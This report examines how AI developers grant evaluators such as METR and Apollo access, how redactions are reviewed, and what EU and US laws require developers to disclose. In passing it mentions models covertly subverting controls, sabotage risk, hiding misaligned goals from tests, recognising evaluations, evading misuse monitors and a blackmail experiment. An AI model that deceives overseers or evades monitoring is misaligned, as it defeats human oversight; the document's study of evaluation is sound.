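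Evaluators' dependence on a developer for access can affect their report even when the developer has no veto. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face incident. The evaluators also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they stood by their findings. But they also said their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting were shaped by the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. Removing that pressure would take several evaluators with secure access, or a duty on developers to admit them, because a contract that guarantees editorial independence can't remove it.

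### Anthropic's three levels of access

Anthropic published its terms in October, the same week Reuters reported on the dispute. A later Reuters story, carried by NDTV, describes three levels.

| Level | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact passages and the evaluator can challenge this publicly |
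| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

METR is at the third level. Six of its employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

These exclusions protect customers' privacy, the company's legal advice and its trade secrets, and none of them depends on a fear that METR would misuse what it learned. The exclusion of architecture could matter a great deal for interpretability, because anyone who handles raw activations from every layer learns how wide and deep the model is. Anthropic could avoid this by giving METR tools that name the active features and describe layers as fractions of the model's depth, but METR would then be relying on Anthropic's tools to check Anthropic's conclusions.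 METR would probably need excluded information to train its own feature dictionary.

Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may question them in public as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. For example, METR could write that a redacted passage contains a fact readers need to judge a particular claim. This gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly, since a public complaint from an evaluator it invited would be embarrassing.

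SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the first level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider expanding its rights afterwards. A trial period makes sense because a careless report on this material could help someone build a weapon. But it also means that Anthropic approves SecureBio's review and then decides whether to expand its rights, which gives SecureBio a reason to be agreeable when readers know least about its independence.

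### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models. Each agreement covers a separate subject, and the organizations' rights to publish differ.

| Assessor | What it examines | Where the results go |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Two public reports, after redaction |
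| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The public, after redaction |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | The public, except results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

The most detailed terms are in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which announces that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert controls, whether tests can provoke such subversion, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

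According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises a TechCrunch story, Apollo can use relevant code and datasets, as well as results from training runs with the available reasoning traces and rewards. It can also query versions of a model saved partway through training. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to conceal data merely because it is unfavourable.

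According to terms that thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request redactions just because a finding looks bad. Apollo can therefore publish a conclusion that readers cannot check, but it may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally *attests* to it, meaning that the company confirms it as true, or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that OpenAI used a deception probe to guide a model's training. If Apollo found the probe in the training records, it could report the fact, subject to redaction. If the records were out of scope, it would have to ask for an attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this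 limited Apollo's conclusions, but it couldn't repeat what the engineer had said.

The rule has a sensible purpose, because people misremember and an offhand remark is poor evidence for a public accusation. But it gives OpenAI control over the facts that are hardest to document. A reader who learns that OpenAI declined to give an attestation knows that something is missing but can't tell whether it matters.

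Goodfire's pilot is the most directly about interpretability. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that Goodfire's researchers will have deep access to OpenAI's models and systems, including internal signals from training. They will use Goodfire's software to look for known risks and unexpected behaviour that conventional monitoring might miss. OpenAI's researchers are the primary audience, but Goodfire says it will publish some of what it learns as the work progresses.

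Goodfire, the assessor with the closest view of OpenAI's internals, has promised the public the least. OpenAI may fix faults more quickly as a result, but outsiders won't be able to compare the findings Goodfire publishes with those it doesn't. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes it.

Goodfire also has commercial ties to the companies it might assess. Anthropic invested $1 million in it in 2025. IT之家 cites a report in The Information that a senior OpenAI manager proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, about four times its February valuation. Goodfire's management preferred to stay independent and sell its technology to several developers. A business that hopes to sell to large developers has a reason not to embarrass any of them. However, neither the investment nor the offer shows that Goodfire would distort a finding, and turning down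 the offer suggests it values its independence.

### The gap between the pledge and the pilots

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Critics found the November terms much narrower than that promise.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio). She said employees matter because they point out what an evaluator has overlooked. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation.

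Mother Jones objected that in many cases OpenAI both approves each member of the assessor's team and chooses the staff they interview. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but other accounts describe the same restrictions on interviews. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment was narrower than the one METR had proposed. thezvi adds that none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job.

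OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face incident. He said the new terms showed that Altman's pledge was an "overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. The three have an obvious grievance, and the dismissals may have been justified. Even if they were, an employee who knows about them may hesitate to tell an evaluator anything without clearance.

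OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can request statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its outside assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

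The disagreement intensified in December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, accused OpenAI of treating the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Researchers at Nightingale said this might leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive result. OpenAI called the claim a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026).

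Outsiders can't yet tell who is right about the scope, but they know about the disagreement because Apollo Research insisted on the right to describe the limits of its work. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the pilot. It doesn't require OpenAI to reveal trade secrets, and it is the only condition of the pilot that has given the public something useful so far.

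### How METR reviewed five redactions

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text of a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. The report drew on several kinds of evidence, including interpretability investigations. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed the passages Anthropic had redacted from the public version.

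METR looked at the general nature and extent of the redactions and whether it agreed with the stated reasons for them. It also considered whether each redaction fairly balanced Anthropic's legitimate interests against the public's interest in transparency, and whether the hidden material bore on any of METR's disagreements with the report.

| Redacted passages | Anthropic's reason | METR's judgement of the reason |
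|---|---|---|
| Three | Intellectual property protection | Appropriate |
| One | Intellectual property protection | The passage contains no intellectual property but is commercially sensitive |
| One | Public safety | "Public safety and operational security" would be more accurate |

METR concluded that disclosing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It thought Anthropic could release some information from one of them with little downside. The redacted material did not greatly affect METR's conclusions.

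Four of the five redactions were made for commercial reasons, not to keep information from dangerous people. Anthropic's labels made this clear even before METR checked them. METR made small corrections to two of the labels, which show that it compared each stated reason with the redacted text.

Anthropic also gave METR information beyond the redacted material, privately answering many of its more than two dozen questions. METR says it didn't assess whether each of those answers should have been in the report. It had raised a significant concern about whether parts of the training rewarded models for seeking power, but downgraded this to a minor concern after Anthropic sent more information. METR told readers that an automated scan had failed on 4% of the training environments and that Anthropic had made a basic check of those by hand, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of the rest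 of the information.

Anthropic reviewed METR's report before publication under a mutual non-disclosure agreement. As a result, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. METR said this information wasn't essential to any major conclusion.

Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review. A veto can mislead readers even if every published review is accurate. If a developer commissions ten reviews, six favourable and four critical, and blocks three of the critical ones, the public sees six favourable reviews and only one critical one. METR had one safeguard against this. Anthropic let it say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if nothing had appeared. METR said in March that it wanted to limit future agreements to redactions, and by October Anthropic had agreed to terms without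 a veto.

The redactions didn't stop METR from criticising the report. One objection concerned a survey in which none of 16 Anthropic employees thought the model could soon be made to replace an entry-level researcher. The published system card showed that five of them had first given more positive answers and changed them after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. Any careful reader of both documents could have made this point, so evaluators are sometimes useful because they have time to read everything.

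An earlier review shows that a developer can withhold details and still tell readers that they matter. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found that two sets of redacted details mattered to METR's assessment: the increase in computing used to train Claude Opus 4, and the differences between that model and Opus 4.1. METR agreed that the details should stay private but recommended a summary. The final report accordingly told readers that Anthropic had shared this information with METR, so they knew that part of the argument relied on information they couldn't see.

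### How evaluators keep a developer's secrets

Developers have a stronger case for refusing access if evaluators are careless. METR published its precautions in February 2026. Its confidentiality policy sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed, and staff put the level at the front of channel and document names so nobody has to remember it.

Under the tightest restrictions, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and only they can query it or read its answers. METR gives each model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. The researchers also work on a private copy of METR's analysis code, because changes to the shared version might reveal confidential information.

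Some of the precautions cover less obvious leaks. A meeting title may appear on a screen outside the room, and a bet on a public prediction market can reveal what the bettor knows. Even a truthful denial can leak information. If an evaluator says it has no access to one company's new model, then declines to answer about another's, a listener may infer that it has access to the second. METR trains new staff with mock questioning and keeps a log of slips and near misses.

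These measures also address the companies' fear that an evaluator will take their secrets to a rival. If the people who study Anthropic's models can't see the work on OpenAI's, METR can work with both. However, METR's *Updates* lists two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident.

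Secrecy can also keep warnings from the public. METR tells its staff not to comment on developers based on nonpublic information, and to avoid sweeping comparisons, such as saying that no company is close to a given ability. An informal remark of that kind could reveal a secret by elimination. Under these rules, an evaluator who is privately alarmed can warn people only through a formal report, which the developer may have the right to redact.

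Government evaluators also have to decide whether to name the models they test. In May 2024 the body now called the UK AI Security Institute published test results for five language models under colour names, without identifying their developers. Readers could see how leading models performed as a group, but customers could not tell which ones to avoid.

### What a check of redactions can assure the public

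An independent review of a redacted report is valuable mainly because the reviewer can tell whether a redaction covers a trade secret or something embarrassing, which readers can't. In 2025 METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, which gave readers some assurance that Anthropic hadn't quietly altered other parts of the text.

The reviewer can also state whether the hidden material would change the conclusion. METR does this at the start of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, none of the companies redacted anything important to its conclusions. The companies could decide which nonpublic evidence METR disclosed, but METR (2026) says they had no editorial control. A short statement about redactions reveals none of a developer's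 secrets, and any evaluator could include one.

However, a reviewer's judgment that a redaction is immaterial applies only to the reviewer's own question. The layer at which Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder may be irrelevant to whether a model is dangerous overall, so a risk reviewer could fairly call its redaction immaterial. But a researcher would need to know the layer to repeat the experiment.

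A reviewer can agree that a redaction is justified and still find the surrounding analysis flawed. METR accepted all five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report but found significant problems with the report's reasoning. METR was "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Opus was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. If a developer reports that it found no deception circuit, a reviewer can confirm what share of the model the search covered and why the list of features is secret, but would need a second search to find out whether the first one missed something.

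A reviewer who works mainly from the developer's documents and answers may also never learn about a damaging result that the developer leaves out of both. In 2025, METR tried to reduce this risk by asking Anthropic to complete a checklist of assumptions that METR's assessment depended on. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report. A dishonest company could still lie, but it would have to do so in writing instead of just leaving something out. METR published the questions but couldn't publish the answers.

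Embedded evaluators are more likely to find what the documents omit, provided they can read internal messages and talk to anyone they choose. An evaluator limited to a fixed list of files and approved interviewees can report every request the developer refused, but won't know to ask about an experiment that nobody has mentioned.

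## What does the law require developers to disclose, and what may they withhold?

An embedded evaluator sees only what the developer's contract allows, but the law entitles some people to information even if the developer doesn't want to share it. In the European Union, these people include the regulator and anyone an automated system has turned down. Several American states have given such rights to their own officials and the public, and Illinois will extend them to an auditor in 2028.

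None of the legal provisions described here mentions interpretability. They cover it only through general terms, such as "meaningful information about the logic involved" in Europe or "all materials reasonably necessary" in Illinois. A developer therefore has to disclose a finding about a model's internals only when it is relevant to something else the law covers, such as why a lender refused a loan or whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

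These disclosure duties fall on companies that develop models or use them to make decisions about people. They don't require an outside researcher who traces a circuit in an open-weight model to report it, and they don't forbid her to publish it.

Some of the rules haven't taken effect yet. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the start dates for the three American states.

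| Rule | Who receives information | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A person affected by an automated decision | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A person affected by a decision that used a high-risk system | Start date open to argument |
| EU AI Act, Articles 53, 55, 91 and 92 | Mainly the European Commission | In force |
| California SB 53 | The state and the public | In force since January 2026 |
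| New York RAISE Act | The state and the public | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The state, an auditor and the public | Starts on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | An outside auditor | Voluntary |

### The person affected by a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that a computer makes without human involvement and that significantly affect someone, such as refusing a loan. Article 15(1)(h) lets that person ask for meaningful information about the logic behind the decision.

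The Court of Justice of the European Union considered how much information that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had concluded from an automated assessment that she couldn't afford it. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its method. The agency claimed a trade secret and lost in court in 2019, but still gave her no further information.

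The information the agency had given CK didn't fit the refusal. The agency said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the score it sent her suggested very good credit. A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought the agency should disclose its formula, CK's value on each factor and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what the agency disclosed.

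The Court of Justice instead held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets that standard. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. It also held that a company must explain its system even if the system is complicated.

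The lender in the credit-score example could probably meet this standard without revealing any weights. Suppose it accepts anyone who scores at least 550. The woman it turned down scored 480 with three missed payments, and would have scored 560 with one. The lender could tell her that it used her income, missed payments and years in her job, and that it would have accepted her if she had missed only one payment. She could then check its record of her payments and challenge the decision if the record was wrong.

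That answer also does little to help someone copy the model. A list of exact contributions can reveal a linear model's weights at once, but the Court didn't require one. Because the right covers only decisions about the person asking, the lender doesn't have to explain thousands of invented applications.

A company that uses a neural network could have more trouble with the words "actually applied". If it sent a persuasive but wrong attribution map, it wouldn't have explained the procedure it applied. The Court held that if the assessment behind the decision to refuse CK differed from the one the agency had described to her, the agency had to explain how it reached the real one.

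### Who decides whether something is a trade secret?

EU law protects information as a trade secret if it meets three conditions. People who normally deal with that kind of information must not generally know it or have ready access to it, its secrecy must give it commercial value, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The lender's formula in the example might not meet the first condition, since anyone who can obtain four exact scores can work out the three weights and the constant.

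The Court held that a company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret must give the material to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court weighs the company's interests against the person's right to understand and challenge the decision, and can order the company to disclose all or part of the material. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data, as the list of scores in CK's case might have done.

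Austria had a law that generally denied people access to their data whenever access would compromise a trade secret. The Court ruled that a country can't settle this question in advance, because it has to be weighed case by case. The Court also repeated a principle from the GDPR's preamble that protecting trade secrets shouldn't be a reason to withhold all information.

This arrangement resembles METR's check of Anthropic's redactions, except that the company can't choose the reviewer or decline the review. The authority's staff have a duty of secrecy, so the company can show them a formula without releasing it to competitors. But somebody has to bring a complaint first, and CK's dispute had lasted more than five years when the Court ruled.

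### Decisions that involve a language model

If an employer lets a language model reject job applicants without a person's involvement, the applicants can use Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR to ask the employer to explain the decision. The GDPR doesn't give a right to an explanation of everything a chatbot writes, so someone who asks for a recipe can't use the article to demand the model's reasoning trace.

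The employer may have seen only a summary of the trace, and even the full text may omit the real reason, but the employer still can't use the model's complexity as an excuse. It could ask the developer for better information, have a person make the decisions, or use a simpler model. The right could therefore increase demand for reliable interpretability tools without requiring developers to publish what the tools show.

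Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right, which covers some decisions that people make with an AI system's help. It applies to most of the uses that Annex III lists as *high-risk*, including credit scoring and recruitment. A person can ask the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so CK would still rely on the GDPR.

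It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, the Act's remaining provisions generally took effect on 2 August 2026. Article 86 isn't in the chapter that sets the requirements for high-risk systems, so on that reading people already have the right. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the amendments postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules for high-risk systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services. A lender could argue that none of its systems legally counts as high-risk until then.

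Until a court settles the point, anyone turned down by a fully automated system has a stronger case under the GDPR. The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that they were still under negotiation after the AI amendments took effect.

### What the European regulator can see

The AI Act has separate rules for *general-purpose* models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can perform many kinds of task. Article 53 requires developers of these models to keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission or national authorities on request. The documentation must include the model's architecture, number of parameters, main design choices and training process.

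Developers often treat these details as secrets. Anthropic doesn't let METR's embedded staff see its models' architecture, but it can't cite confidentiality to withhold it from the Commission. Developers of open-source models don't have to keep this documentation unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls *systemic risk*.

For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the developer to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks. The documentation must describe those evaluations and their results, so it is the most likely way for an interpretability finding to reach the regulator. A finding like Anthropic's about Claude Opus 4.6 recognizing when it is being tested belongs in the documentation if the developer uses it to judge the model's safety, but a diagram of how the model adds two numbers probably doesn't.

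Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation and any other information it needs to check whether the developer is complying. If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can ask for access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

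That wording looks broad enough to cover activations, though Article 92 doesn't mention them or the weights. A developer might reply that the Commission could answer its question using a version of the model without safeguards, plus its reasoning traces. The Commission would then have to explain why it needed more, and the mixed results of white-box tools in recent audits would make that harder.

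A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The documentation duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers in August 2026, but developers of models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), changes made in July expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

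Article 78 requires Commission officials and the experts they appoint to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to request only strictly necessary data. The Commission could learn that a developer's misuse monitor is easy to evade and press the developer to fix it without telling the public how the monitor works. This is sensible for findings that would mainly help attackers, but it also means that a developer can comply fully with the Act while outside researchers learn nothing about its model's internals.

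Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amended text, shows that the Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except tests in real-world conditions. A team that trains a small network to study how it learns clock arithmetic therefore does not have to give the Commission documentation. A developer that studies an unfinished model has no duty under the Act at that stage, but it may have to document the results once it releases the model.

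### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail about how developers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55.

Developers of models with systemic risk who sign the Code's safety chapter agree, with some exceptions, to give independent evaluators free access after release. That access covers the most capable version on the market, its reasoning traces, and a version with the fewest safeguards. Only the traces show anything about how the model reached an answer, and an evaluator who wanted to train a probe would also need access to the model's internal activations.

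Signatories send the Commission a full report on each model's risks. They publish a summary when the public needs one to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove anything from it that would weaken a safeguard or expose sensitive commercial information. The Commission may therefore read a detailed account of an interpretability test that the public summary describes only as "internal analyses".

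### What American states' officials learn

California's law applies to developers of *frontier models*, which it defines as general models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. It concerns only *catastrophic risk*, meaning the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. New York and Illinois use the same thresholds. None of the three laws would cover a finding that a model gives lower scores to job applicants from one part of town.

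California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model. All frontier developers must report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours instead of 15 days.

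One type of critical safety incident occurs when a model uses deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A probe or an activation oracle might provide the evidence that a model deceived its developer rather than made a mistake, so an interpretability finding could start the 15-day reporting period.

The definition excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, so it wouldn't cover the results of an auditing game or the blackmail in Anthropic's experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5. California's reporting form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the event involved internal use, so a developer could complete it without attaching any activations.

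These reports are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists can't use it to obtain them. But California forbids confidentiality agreements and other contracts that stop certain employees from telling the state's attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An interpretability researcher at the company might be covered. The Illinois protection covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not help an embedded evaluator who works for somebody else.

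### Illinois auditors

From January 2028, Illinois will require developers with revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins describes this as the first such requirement in the United States. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the developer to show the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published with redactions.

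The developer can protect its secrets by requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises, make no notes or copies, and keep what they learn confidential. These conditions suit an auditor who reads policies and test reports. They would be a serious obstacle for one examining activations, who could not check a feature dictionary just by reading it, without a computer.

However, the auditor checks whether the company follows the law, including the safety framework the law requires it to write, not whether the model is safe. If the company promises in its framework to test each new model with deception probes, the auditor can ask for the results and check that somebody ran the tests. If the framework doesn't mention interpretability, the auditor has little reason to ask about it. Detailed promises about interpretability therefore expose more of a developer's work to inspection, which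 gives developers a bad incentive to promise less.

The auditor will probably also review redactions. The redaction rules are in the same section of the Act as the duties being audited, so an auditor could report that a developer had redacted a passage without good reason. METR was able to review Anthropic's redactions only because Anthropic invited it to.

The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, although the developer can pay the auditor as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, so Goodfire couldn't be its auditor if Anthropic still held the stake. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates at first, since financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience.

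The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days, along with a summary. The report must describe the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor saw, so readers should be able to tell whether anyone outside the company examined the model's internals. But the developer redacts the report first, and DLA Piper (2026) points out that the law leaves these redactions to the developer's discretion.

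The state also has a right only to the redacted report. The Act doesn't require the developer to give officials an unredacted copy, though it exempts any they hold from public records requests, which suggests that lawmakers expected them to obtain some. The private auditor may therefore know more about a model than the officials who enforce the law. In Europe, by contrast, a company that claims a trade secret against someone like CK has to show the information to a public authority or a court.

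President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Illinois will let a developer follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's rules, but only if the federal measure requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The accord doesn't appear to qualify because it is voluntary.

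### What the public can read

California requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report with each new model, and a system card can serve as the report. Most of the required contents are basic, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The law encourages them to disclose more but doesn't require it, so the long interpretability sections in Anthropic's recent cards go well beyond the legal minimum.

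Developers can redact these documents where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. For each redaction, they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating its purpose. They must keep the full text for five years.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
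| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal duties | Much the same | Same as California |
| Who can see the full text under the law | No outside reviewer named | No compulsory auditor | The auditor, from 2028 |
| Highest fine for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Highest fine for a later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

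Davis Polk's *New York joins California* describes both states' test as whether a redaction is "necessary". New York's governor negotiated amendments to bring the law closer to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments also give the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write further rules. A developer that already keeps California's record of what it removed and why will be well prepared for whatever the department asks.

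Illinois requires the same explanation of each redaction, and requires the developer to keep the full audit report for as long as the model is in use plus five years. The full report matters for interpretability because a later study may show that an early interpretation of a model was wrong, and anyone checking what the developer knew at the time would need the original text.

The grounds for redaction don't include embarrassment or commercial sensitivity in general. If Anthropic had published its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 to comply with California's law, it would have needed to show that the passage METR called merely commercially sensitive was a trade secret or fitted another ground. Illinois lawmakers seem to have left out general commercial sensitivity deliberately, since they let developers use security measures to protect "confidential business information" from careless handling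 by auditors but didn't include that phrase in the grounds for redaction.

The permitted grounds for redaction cover some interpretability findings better than others. A developer could cite public safety to withhold the list of features that its misuse monitor reads, and trade secrets to withhold the number of layers in the model. It would have more trouble justifying the removal of a finding that the model behaves worse when it doesn't recognise a test, because that finding wouldn't help attackers or rivals much. But the duty to explain covers only material that the developer put in the document and then removed, so a summary can leave out an entire experiment without disclosing the omission.

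The rule against false statements partly closes that gap. No frontier developer in California may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a developer announces that its probes found no sign of deception, but knows that a second set of probes did. It had no duty to publish either result, but publishing only the favourable one could make its statement misleading. Letting readers mistake a partial search of a model for a complete one might also be misleading.

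Someone would have to discover the omission before the developer could be fined, and the fine would be small. The maximum of $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold. In Illinois only the attorney general can sue under the Act, so a researcher who suspects that a developer has hidden a bad result can report it but can't sue. An employee who has seen both sets of probe readings is in a much better position to prove that the developer hid the result.
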